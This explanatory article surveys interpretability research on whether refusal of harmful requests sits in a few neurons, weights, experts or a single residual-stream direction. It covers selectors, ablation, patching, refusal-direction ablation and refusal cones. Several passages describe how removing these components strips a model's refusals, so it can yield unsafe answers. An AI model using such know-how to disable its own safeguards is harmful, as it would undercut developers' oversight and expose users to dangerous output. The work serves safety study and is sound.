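# Is harmful-request processing localised to a few fixed components of language models?

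## What would it mean for harmful-request processing to sit in a few components?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train the chat assistants built on such models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with violence or fraud. An assistant should refuse to answer "How do I blow up a house?" but should answer "How do I blow up a balloon?" The questions differ by one word, so the difference in response has to come from the calculations the model performs between receiving the question and producing the first word of the reply.

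Harmful-request processing is everything a model computes between reading a harmful request and responding to it, including recognising the harm, refusing, or complying. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, have spent several years looking for the parts responsible. Some report that a small, fixed set of parts is responsible. Others, sometimes using the same models, find that many parts contribute and that the parts identified vary with the method of analysis.

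### Safety training and refusals

A model first learns to predict the next token on a huge body of text. This gives it language and knowledge, but it learns to reliably refuse harmful requests only through further training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the common sequence in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*: the model imitates example answers to instructions (supervised fine-tuning), then learns to favour the answers that people rate more highly (preference learning). Safety examples can be included at either stage.

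The house and the balloon come from *Refuse without Refusal* by Kim and Kim (2026), who analysed the structure of answers in a safety-training dataset. Most consist of a stock refusal followed by a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 256 such examples and about a thousand ordinary ones. It then complied with only 2% of harmful requests, but it also answered only about 40% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and it refused the one about the balloon. This could mislead anyone looking for the responsible components, since a component that becomes active whenever a model refuses may be responding to alarming words rather than to harm.

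Refusal needs a definition. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies responses as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance, according to how much of the requested content they provide. An apology followed by the requested instructions therefore counts as compliance. By that standard, 16 recent models complied at least partly in 21% of their responses to 200 harmful prompts.

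Models also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as missing information. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) therefore reserves the term "safety-based refusal" for responses that treat the request as unsafe, illegal or otherwise disallowed. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) argues that refusals due to ignorance and refusals for safety share a common core before they diverge. If so, a component involved in refusing generally could easily be mistaken for one that recognises harmful requests.

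Newer training further blurs the distinction between refusing and complying. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a method, introduced with GPT-5, that trains the model to be as helpful as it safely can. Its example is a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from someone planning a party or building explosives. A model trained this way may give a reply that falls between refusal and compliance, which a search will miss if it labels every reply as one or the other.

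### The parts of a transformer

The models in question are transformers. Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023 and which turns up in several of these studies, is a convenient specimen. It has about seven billion weights, the individual numbers that training adjusts. For each token it keeps a running vector of 4,096 numbers, the residual stream, and passes it through 32 layers. Every layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as

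$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, Attn is the layer's attention module, MLP is its feed-forward block, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention output is added. Because layers only add to the stream, the final vector is the token's initial vector plus all the attention and MLP outputs (ignoring some rescaling between steps). The model turns this final vector into probabilities for the next token.

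Attention heads move information between tokens. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads in each layer, 1,024 in all, and each head has about 2.1 million weights. A head working at the last token of a question compares that token with the earlier ones, gives each a degree of attention, and copies a mixture of information from their vectors, weighted by that attention. The end of the question, where the reply begins, can therefore carry information about both "blow up" and "balloon".

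The feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately. In Llama-2-7B, two weight matrices each turn the 4,096 incoming numbers into 11,008. The block passes one set through a nonlinear function and multiplies the two sets pair by pair. Each of the 11,008 products is the activation of one neuron. A third matrix holds an output vector for each neuron. The block scales each vector by its neuron's activation and adds the results to the residual stream. Each neuron therefore has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights. As Barez and colleagues explain, a single neuron often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a human, which makes it risky to name a neuron after the first concept seen to activate it.

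The meaning of "neuron" also varies between studies. Some use it for a row or column of any weight matrix, including attention matrices, as Li, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* A single row, which produces one output number, is better called a weight row.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the one feed-forward block in a layer with several parallel ones, the experts. In Mixtral 8x7B, which Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, introduced, each of the 32 layers has eight. A small network called the router scores the eight for every token, sends the token's vector to the two with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs in proportion to those scores:

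$$y = \sum_{i} G(x)_i \, E_i(x)$$

$E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $G(x)_i$ is its share, which is zero for the six experts left out. The model has 47 billion weights but uses only 13 billion for each token. An expert need not specialise in a subject, and Jiang and colleagues found no obvious pattern by topic in the router's choices.

Weights, neurons, heads, layers and experts are components in the sense that a researcher can single one out and change it. This requires access to the model's internals, so the evidence comes mostly from models with public weights. A direction, by contrast, is a line through the space of possible residual-stream vectors, along which harmful and harmless prompts might differ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, classes neurons and heads as coordinates of the architecture. It writes features as directions and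 classes them as hypotheses about the variables a model uses.

### Two accounts

On one account, a few fixed components determine what happens to a harmful request. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) states that safety is located in a small subset of critical neurons rather than spread uniformly across the network. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) lists "sparse safety localization" as a numbered assumption.

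The way models learn to refuse is limited evidence that a few components process harmful requests. Models learn refusal late in training, and a few hundred examples can teach most of it, which would be easy to explain if training only had to adjust a compact mechanism. But training can adjust very few parameters and still affect components throughout the model. Chen and colleagues got fairly strong safety behaviour by learning one scaling factor for every feed-forward neuron, about 0.005% as many numbers as full training would adjust.

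On the rival account, harmful-request processing is spread across the network, because recognising harm takes ordinary language understanding, which nobody expects to find in only a few components. Many components add to the same residual stream, several routes may lead to a refusal, and each method of analysis detects a different part of the processing. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, reaches roughly this view of Mixtral's experts. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that finding a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusal does not show that it is the only representation of refusal, or the whole of it.

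The accounts could also each be right about a different stage. In an example published by OpenAI, the reasoning model o1 decodes a disguised request, recognises the trick, works through the relevant policy and then refuses. The written reasoning shows the order of these steps, but not which components carried them out. Recognition might involve much of the network, while refusal depends on only a few components. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, is similarly cautious. It says that localised components support the idea that some refusal behaviour is modular, but don't show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

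### Four claims in one

"A few components handle harmful requests" bundles together four claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

The set of components has to be small. It has to be selective, so that disabling it leaves other abilities intact, and stable, so that a search with other data or another method finds it again. It also has to be causally decisive, so that changing it changes what the model does with harmful requests. Li, Su and colleagues propose three criteria for a "safety region", a set of parameters said to carry a model's safety behaviour. Their criteria of locality, convergent identifiability and reliability match the last three conditions, in that order. They found that most studies had checked reliability and locality to some extent, but that convergent identifiability remained unverified.

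A set of components could pass some of these tests and fail others. Components that the model needs to read English would be decisive for refusal, since the model must parse a request to recognise it as harmful, but they would not be at all selective. Neurons that respond to violent words might turn up in every search and still have no effect on the answer. A set could also be small, selective and decisive without being the only such set, in which case another search might return different components.

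### Two switches and a lamp

In causal claims, a component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient for an effect if changing that component alone produces the effect.

Refusal can be compared to darkness in a lamp that has two switches, A and B, on the same wire and shines only while both are on. Turning off A alone makes the lamp go dark, so A is sufficient for darkness. If A is taped in the "on" position, B can still turn the lamp off, so A is not necessary for darkness. An experimenter who turns off A concludes that A controls the lamp. Another, who tapes A on and sees the lamp go dark as usual, concludes that A does nothing. Both have observed correctly. Someone who ran the same two experiments on B would get the same results, and might conclude that B is the only switch that matters. Only taping both switches on at once reveals that the lamp can't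 go dark unless at least one of them is free to turn off.

Whether a component is necessary or sufficient also depends on the behaviour in question. If a lamp lights only when two switches are both on, each switch is necessary for light and neither is enough, but turning off either one is enough for darkness. A component could likewise be necessary for complying with harmful requests but not for refusing them.

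Language models may well have this structure. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that one model can contain several valid refusal circuits (sets of connected components that together produce refusals) that share only some components. More generally, Barez and colleagues write that redundant pathways make strict necessity and sufficiency hard to achieve, and that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

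Researchers also use a stricter test of sufficiency, in which they keep only the chosen components working normally and replace the activity of everything else. Almost no small set of components passes, because even components that control a behaviour need other parts of the model to produce it. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) state in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that the weights they identify are necessary for harmful compliance but not sufficient, because a model that keeps only those weights collapses.

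### How few is "few"?

Studies report sizes as percentages or counts of whatever unit they chose, and the units differ enormously.

A model of Llama-2-7B's size has 32 × 11,008 = 352,256 feed-forward neurons, so 5% of them is about 17,600. Each neuron has 12,288 weights, so together these neurons have about 216 million, or around 3% of the model. Five experts in Mixtral are far fewer components, but they have about four times as many weights. Each expert has 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 weights, or about 176 million, so five have about 880 million. In a model with eight billion weights, 0.001% of the weights is only 80,000.

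| Unit | Selection | Share of all such units | Weights involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (Mixtral 8x7B) | 5 of 256 | 2% | about 880 million |
| Neuron (Llama-2-7B) | about 17,600 of 352,256 | 5% | about 216 million |
| Single weight (8-billion-weight model) | 80,000 of 8 billion | 0.001% | 80,000 |
| Direction (residual stream of width 4,096) | 1 dimension of 4,096 | 0.02% | none of its own |

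The five experts thus hold about 11,000 times as many weights as the 0.001% selection. But the weight count can also mislead, because it doesn't show how widely the weights are spread. A set of 80,000 weights would fill fewer than seven neurons if packed together, but could touch tens of thousands if scattered through the network, altering each one very slightly.

A direction fits this scheme worst of all. It is only one line in a space of thousands of dimensions, but every layer can write to it. Any head or neuron whose output lies partly along that line contributes, and Llama-2-7B has more than 350,000 candidates. So even if a single direction affects refusal, the signal along it could come from a few components or from many across the network.

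### Why it matters where the processing sits

If a known set of components registers harm, the most direct use is to monitor them and stop a harmful answer before it appears. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of 1,500 neurons, and it predicted harmful output with an average accuracy of 79.4% on benchmarks not used in its training. Their chosen neurons outperformed randomly chosen ones most clearly when the classifier used few neurons. However, such a monitor needs only neurons that carry information about harm, even if other neurons cause the refusal.

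Repair requires stricter localisation. Li, Su and colleagues describe a central motivation for the search as finding the safety region and freezing it while the model is trained further for another task. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* aims to extend safety to languages with less training data by editing a small number of weights. Both plans need different datasets to pick out the same weights. Otherwise, the developer may freeze the wrong ones. If the region also serves other abilities, freezing it interferes with the new training.

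Small amounts of further training can undo a model's refusals, and *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) attributes this partly to safety's dependence on a small fraction of neurons or on a single direction. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) treats the over-concentration of safety mechanisms as a problem for training methods to solve. Concentration is a plausible cause, but fragility alone does not establish it. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) observes that refusal is learned in post-training and may for that reason be sensitive to later updates. This would also be true of a mechanism spread thinly over the whole network. The remedy would be backup mechanisms if safety is too concentrated, and deeper or longer safety training if safety depends on slight changes across the network.

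## How do researchers look for the responsible components?

A search usually has two steps, which Chen and colleagues describe as locating candidate components and checking that they have a causal effect. First, a scoring rule called a selector ranks all the components by their apparent importance for the behaviour, typically by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. The researchers then change the top-ranked components and see what the model does.

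Researchers rank components first because there are too many combinations to test. They could test Llama-2-7B's 352,256 neurons one at a time, but those neurons form about 62 billion pairs, and testing all the larger groups is infeasible. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied ten models that accept both images and text. They started with about a million units per model, counting attention channels as well as feed-forward units, and their selector left between 1,800 and 2,300 candidates for causal testing. If a selector misses an important component, causal testing won't find it either.

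### Scores based on activity

The simplest selectors compare average activity. For unit $n$, Li, Zhang and colleagues compute a standardised difference:

$$d_n = \frac{\bar a_n^{\text{harm}} - \bar a_n^{\text{safe}}}{s_n}$$

The two averages are the unit's mean activation on harmful and on harmless prompts, and $s_n$ is its typical spread within each group. Without dividing by $s_n$, the formula gives the plain difference in means. To avoid selecting units that merely respond to words such as "weapon", the researchers used only harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered. The two groups still differ in subject matter as well as in whether the model refused, so this helps only partly.

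Chen and colleagues compare two versions of a model instead, one from before safety training and one from after it. Both versions read the same answers, written by one of them, and each neuron's score is the root mean square difference between its two activations:

$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{\text{before}}(t) - a_i^{\text{after}}(t)\right)^2}$$

Here $t$ runs over the $N$ tokens of the answers. The score picks out neurons whose activity safety training altered, for whatever reason.

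In a mixture-of-experts model, the frequency with which the router selects an expert can take the place of activation. Siddiky counts how often Mixtral's router picks expert $e$ in layer $l$, divides by all the selections in that layer, and subtracts the harmless figure from the harmful one:

$$g_{l,e} = \tilde A^{\text{harm}}_{l,e} - \tilde A^{\text{safe}}_{l,e}, \qquad \tilde A_{l,e} = \frac{A_{l,e}}{\sum_j A_{l,j}}$$

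If a router split its choices evenly among eight experts, each would have a share of 0.125. An expert with a share of 0.20 on harmful prompts and 0.12 on harmless ones has a gap of 0.08, which is above Siddiky's threshold of 0.05. But Siddiky chose that threshold after inspecting the scores, which came from ten prompts in each group, so some experts may have exceeded it by chance.

### Scores based on estimated effect

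A component can be very active and have no influence on the answer, so other selectors try to estimate what would happen without it. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, adapted two scores that engineers had devised for making models smaller. The first, Wanda, multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its input:

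$$I_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

$W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of that input's squared values over all tokens in the sample. A weight of 0.1 on an input of size 50 scores 5, while a weight of 2 on an input of size 1 scores 2. Wanda estimates how much a layer's output would change if the weight were zero, but doesn't consider whether later layers use that output.

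The second score, SNIP, does look at the final answer. It starts from the loss, $L = -\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})$, which is low when the model finds a given response likely. It then multiplies each weight by the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes:

$$I_{ij} = \left| W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|$$

SNIP scores each weight by estimating how much the loss would change if that weight were set to zero. Setting $W_{ij}$ to zero changes it by $-W_{ij}$, so the loss should change by roughly $-W_{ij} \cdot \partial L / \partial W_{ij}$, and the score is the absolute value of this estimate. The estimate assumes the loss changes linearly with the weight, which may be a poor approximation when the change is large. SNIP also scores each weight separately, so it can miss weights that matter only in combination.

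Orgad and colleagues drop the absolute value when they look for weights that support harmful answers. A negative product then means that removing the weight would make the response less likely, so the weight supports the response, while a positive product means that the weight holds the response back. A weight that scores −0.2 on half the prompts and +0.2 on the other half has an average absolute score of 0.2 but an average signed score of zero. Removing all the weights with high absolute scores may therefore remove some that support the response and some that hold it back. Orgad and colleagues keep the absolute value when they look for weights that general abilities need, because a weight that strongly affects those abilities in either direction is worth protecting.

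Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, test seven selectors, including two more elaborate ways of assigning credit. Both start from the difference, at the end of the prompt, between the model's scores for words that typically open a refusal and its scores for words that typically open a compliant answer. Ordinary gradients can be close to zero for an important component whose effect has levelled off. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient at several points (16 in this study) on a path from a neutral baseline to the component's actual value, then multiplying the average by the distance between the two. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the difference in scores. At each layer, it divides each unit's credit among the units that feed into it, roughly in proportion to their contributions.

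Eswar and colleagues calculate each row's credit separately for harmful prompts and for matched harmless ones, then take the difference. This largely cancels out the credit of rows that help with any prompt.

### How the formula changes the ranking

In a made-up example, unit A's activation averages 5.0 on harmful prompts and 4.8 on harmless ones, while unit B's averages 0.6 and 0.1. A unit's gradient is how much some measure of refusal would rise if the unit's activation rose by one. In this example, it is 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B.

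| Score | Unit A | Unit B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation on harmful prompts | 5.0 | 0.6 | A |
| Difference between harmful and harmless means | 0.2 | 0.5 | B |
| Difference × gradient | 0.002 | 0.45 | B |

A ranks first by raw activity because it is highly active on every prompt. B ranks first by difference in means, but its score is only 2.5 times A's. When the gradient is included, B's score is 225 times A's, because the usual shift in B's activity between harmless and harmful prompts should raise the refusal measure by about 0.45, while the usual shift in A's should barely change it.

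The standardised difference could reverse the order again. If the spread within each group is 0.05 for A's activation and 1.0 for B's, then A scores 4 and B scores 0.5. A would be an excellent indicator of harmful prompts, even though it has almost no effect on refusal.

### Subtracting what other abilities need

Because refusing also takes ordinary language processing, a selector will give high scores to components that are not specific to safety. Wei and colleagues therefore score the weights twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions and answers. If $S^{s}$ is the set of weights that rank highest for safety and $S^{u}$ the set that rank highest for general usefulness, they keep

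$$S = S^{s} \setminus S^{u}$$

which means everything in the first set that is not also in the second. Orgad and colleagues do the same for weights that support harmful answers. Eswar and colleagues use a softer version, which lowers a row's score in proportion to its importance for general language.

Subtraction makes the result more selective, but it also excludes any component that is essential both to refusing and to following instructions, so the remaining set can't include everything the model uses to refuse. And because the researchers have already removed from the set the weights that ordinary tasks need most, it's not very surprising if the model can still do those tasks after the intervention. Tests of abilities that played no part in the subtraction are better evidence of selectivity.

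### Changing the candidates

Ablation is the most direct intervention. The researcher removes a component's contribution, for example by fixing its output at zero. If refusals disappear, the component was necessary for them under those conditions. If they persist, the component may still normally contribute to refusals, because other components can compensate. Li, Zhang and colleagues look for such backups by running their search three times. In each new round, they fix the units they have already confirmed at their average values on harmless requests, so that the search can find any components that compensate for them.

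Activation patching replaces a component's activity with activity from another run. For example, a researcher might record a neuron's activity while the model processes a harmless prompt, then insert the recorded value while it processes a harmful one. If the model becomes less likely to refuse, the neuron carried some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. Researchers usually measure the effect only on the next token, but an answer can run to hundreds of tokens, so Chen and colleagues patch throughout the answer. For each new token, they run the safety-trained model on the text so far, record the chosen neurons' activity, and copy it into the model without safety training, which then produces the token. If the answers become safer, copying those neurons' activity is enough to transfer the effect. But other components of the safety-trained model helped to produce that activity,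 so the experiment doesn't show that the chosen neurons compute the safer response on their own.

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream, usually to push the model towards or away from refusal. It can show that a direction controls behaviour. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of such experiments, points out that steering may show how to control a network's reasoning without showing how that reasoning works.

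Weight pruning permanently sets chosen weights to zero. As Orgad and colleagues note, the researcher does not have to decide which token to intervene on or what activity to insert, and can try the altered model on any prompt. Pruning can show that weights are necessary for a behaviour, but it removes them for every prompt, which leaves more room for side effects.

Researchers can also transplant weights between models. *Localizing Safety Alignment* starts with two models of identical architecture, only one of which has had safety training, and copies selected weights from the trained model into the other. If the recipient starts to refuse harmful requests, the copied weights are sufficient to cause refusal in it. But transplanting can only detect differences between the two models. If the model could already recognise harm before safety training, and the training only connected that recognition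 to refusal, the transplant would locate the connection but miss the recognition.

### Controls

Changing thousands of components might alter a model's answers no matter which ones were chosen. The standard check is a matched random control, which repeats the intervention on the same number of randomly chosen components in each layer. Eswar and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B refuse more often by zeroing rows that supported compliance. With these rows zeroed, the model refused prompts about crime 93% of the time, compared with an average of 26% for three matched random sets. The effect therefore depended on which rows were zeroed, not just on how many were zeroed in each layer.

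The number of random sets matters when the gap is small. An ordinary set would beat three random sets by chance one time in four, and ten random sets one time in eleven. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), which studies models that misbehave broadly after training on a narrow task, uses ten random sets of attention heads in its final test and excludes the selected heads from all of them. Li, Zhang and colleagues patch 300 control units and test whether each candidate's effect stands out from the controls' effects. They also correct for the number of candidates, because without a correction, testing 2,000 irrelevant units at the usual 5% level would wrongly confirm about 100 of them.

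Random controls can also be too easy to beat. Removing a few thousand random weights from a model with billions usually does nothing, even when the random weights are as large as the selected ones. Orgad and colleagues ran that control, then a harder one in which they kept the top-ranked weights and pruned the next-ranked group. Pruning that group had a weaker but still noticeable effect, so the boundary of the selected set partly depends on the researchers' choice of cutoff.

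An intervention can beat a random control and still badly damage the model, so researchers also measure general ability, using standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts ordinary text. On medical prompts, zeroing the rows that Eswar and colleagues chose produced 77% refusals, against 0.3% for random sets. But the edit zeroed about a tenth of all the rows, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell to zero.

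Researchers also need to measure how often the model refuses harmless prompts, and their choice of prompts can change the conclusion. The edits for hate and crime looked precise because the model refused at most 8% of matched harmless prompts. On a harder set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, Eswar and colleagues' edits raised refusals from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

Researchers should test components on different prompts from those used to rank them, or the search may find only what is peculiar to its own examples. Chen and colleagues select neurons with one dataset and test them on four others. Tuning creates a similar problem. Eswar and colleagues tried 36 combinations of settings for each search and reported the best one that met their limits on side effects. This somewhat overstates the result, although neighbouring settings usually came within 10 to 20 percentage points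 of it.

Finally, researchers need a way to judge whether the model refused. Many studies search the answer for phrases such as "I cannot", which is quick but unreliable. After pruning, one of Orgad and colleagues' models apologised in 73% of its answers to harmless financial questions, but it declined only 1.4% of the questions outright and usually went on to give a long answer. A phrase search would have counted many of these answers as refusals. It can also count meaningless text as compliance, because such text contains no refusal phrases. Orgad and colleagues therefore use StrongREJECT, an automated judge that scores both willingness to comply and how specific and relevant the information is. *Localizing Safety Alignment* relies on manual inspection of every answer.

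Eswar and colleagues' results are more vulnerable to this problem than most, because they select rows by their effect on the opening words of a refusal, and their automated judge is also sensitive to refusal wording. A model that had learned only to start its answers like refusals might satisfy both the selection criterion and the judge. The researchers argue that this is unlikely because the effect transfers to a separate benchmark with 45 categories of harm, but they concede that a judge less tied to stock phrases would resolve the question.

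### Pushing units outside their normal range

The hypothetical unit A averages 4.8 on harmless prompts and 5.0 on harmful ones. Setting it to zero puts it in a state that it may never reach on a real prompt. Based on its gradient of 0.01, zeroing A should change the refusal measure by 5.0 × 0.01 = 0.05, which is 25 times the 0.002 that the normal difference between harmful and harmless prompts accounts for. For B, the figures are 0.54 for zeroing and 0.45 for the normal difference. Zeroing therefore greatly exaggerates A's role but hardly distorts B's. These estimates also assume that the gradient stays the same all the way to zero, which it may not.

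Replacing the activity with a more ordinary value reduces the problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues use the unit's average over harmless prompts, which would change A from 5.0 to 4.8. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, favours activity taken from another real input, because this disturbs the model's usual distribution of activity less.

Combining normal values from different prompts can put a model in an abnormal state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with two units whose joint activity always stays within a circle of radius $r$. One prompt puts them at $(r, 0)$ and another at $(0, r)$. If an experimenter takes the first unit's value from the first prompt and the second unit's value from the other, the result is $(r, r)$, which is about 1.41$r$ from the centre and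 so outside the circle. This is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it misleads the experimenter if it activates a pathway that the model never uses on real prompts and that happens to give the expected answer.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this could fool a researcher. They planted hidden pathways in four language models and used simple tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she". The pathways stayed inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which interventions had depended on them. Distrusting interventions that move the model's activity far from its natural values failed as a safeguard. On the pronoun task, the interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to stay closer to natural activity than the other successful ones. Methods that search for the most effective direction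 were especially vulnerable. When Liu and Chen ran one such method on models with the more detectable kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of its successes on this task came mostly from those pathways.

Results for unmodified models were mostly more reassuring. In two of the model families, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later neurons working outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure reached about 30% on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen deliberately barred the search from the directions known to matter. Their check can miss cases where every neuron stays within its range and only the combination is unusual. They did not test refusal, so it is unknown how often the problem affects searches for safety components.

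Li, Zhang and colleagues report that patching changed the overall size of the model's internal vectors by less than 0.5% on average. This is a good sign, but Liu and Chen's experiments show that patching can still mislead when activity stays close to natural. A more direct test is to hold the later neurons within the ranges they show when the model gives the same answer without patching, and see how much of patching's effect remains.

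Eswar and colleagues argue that their random controls deal with the problem, since zeroing arbitrary rows in the same layers produces far fewer refusals. The controls do rule out general disruption to the model as the cause, but zeroing the chosen rows in particular could still produce refusals through an unusual mechanism. Eswar and colleagues claim only that zeroing these rows is sufficient to produce refusals, which would be true in either case. Further evidence would be needed to show that the model relies on the same rows when it refuses without interference.

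## Is refusal controlled by a single direction in a model's activations?

The best-known result about where refusal is located comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model they found a direction in the residual stream, rather than a set of neurons or weights, that largely determined whether the model refused.

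### A direction found by subtraction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the residual-stream vectors for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \bar h^{\text{harm}} - \bar h^{\text{safe}}$$

This is the difference in means that selectors use to rank single neurons, applied to the whole vector at once. If the vectors had three numbers instead of thousands, the harmful average might be (4, 1, 2) and the harmless average (1, 1, 6). Then $r$ is (3, 0, −4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0, −0.8). A vector's reading along the direction is its dot product with $\hat r$. The reading is 0.8 for the harmful average and −4.2 for the harmless average, a gap of 5.

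Ablating the direction means subtracting the part of a vector that lies along $\hat r$, which makes the vector's reading zero. In the example, both averages become (3.52, 1, 2.64), so they no longer distinguish the two groups, although individual prompts may still differ in other ways. Adding $r$ to the harmless average moves it exactly onto the harmful one.

The direction $r$ varies with the layer and with the token chosen between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. Arditi and colleagues tested all these candidates and kept the one that affected refusal most while changing other behaviour least. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers when the direction was ablated at every layer and token. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests, such as when Gemma 7B declined to list the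 health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. After ablation, scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly stayed within the margin of error, but scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about misinformation and conspiracies.

Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal. They described the work as an existence proof, said their method of extracting the direction was probably not the best, and did not determine what the direction represents. It might represent harm or danger rather than refusal, and later studies have reported separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

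One of their own results limits the claim that refusal requires this direction. Meta's default system prompt for Llama-2, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, contains safety guidelines. With the direction ablated, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of a standard set of requests without this prompt, but to only 4.4% with it.

### Many parts can write to one direction

A direction is not a component, because every attention module and feed-forward block can write to it. The reading along $\hat r$ after the last layer is the initial reading plus all their contributions:

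$$\hat r \cdot h_L = \hat r \cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( \hat r \cdot \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \hat r \cdot \mathrm{MLP}_\ell \right)$$

Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer, which cancels whatever any component writes along it, so their experiment cannot distinguish whether the signal comes from a few components or many. For example, a value of 10 along the direction could come from one attention head that contributes 10 or from a thousand neurons that contribute 0.01 each, and ablation removes the same 10 in both cases.

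In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) looked for the sources of the refusal direction in four models. They removed the direction from the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward blocks, then dropped blocks from the intervention one at a time as long as the effect persisted. Intervening on 28–48% of the blocks before the chosen layer kept 88–101% of the full effect. They conclude that the models do not encode refusal diffusely.

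That is sparse at the level of blocks, but each block is large. The sets contain 10 to 13 blocks, including eight feed-forward blocks in Gemma 2 2B. In a model with Llama-2-7B's dimensions, eight feed-forward blocks would hold about 88,000 neurons, and the experiment does not show how many of them matter. The direction is also spread across many of the residual stream's coordinates, since the intervention needed about half of them to keep most of its effect. In Qwen3-4B, intervening only on the blocks outside the selected set had a substantial effect, so the signal in that model has other sources too.

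Siu and colleagues found that attention blocks supply most of the signal that separates harmful from harmless content, while the contributions of feed-forward blocks are more spread out and sometimes work against the refusal direction. A single direction can therefore summarise the combined output of ten or more blocks.

### Cones of directions

Subtracting averages gives exactly one direction for each layer and token, so it cannot show whether other directions would also work. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead searched for directions by their effects. They started from random vectors and adjusted each one until adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely and ablating it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

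They then looked for whole regions in which every direction meets these conditions. The regions have the form

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

where $b_1, \dots, b_N$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. With two such vectors, the region is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. In general it is a cone. The coefficients $\lambda_i$ cannot be negative, because a negative amount of a refusal direction would work against refusal.

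Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and found that the weakest ones became less effective as the number of dimensions rose, with a faster decline in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, going beyond four dimensions brought no further benefit.

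A cone does not by itself establish that a model has several refusal mechanisms, since all its directions might feed the same later computation. Even perpendicular directions can depend on each other. If $\hat v$ is perpendicular to $\hat r$, then removing $\hat v$ from the residual stream leaves the reading along $\hat r$ unchanged at that point:

$$\hat r \cdot \big(h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v\big) = \hat r \cdot h$$

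But later layers take the altered stream as input. If what they write along $\hat r$ normally depends on the signal along $\hat v$, the reading along $\hat r$ will change further on. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this with two perpendicular refusal directions, where ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

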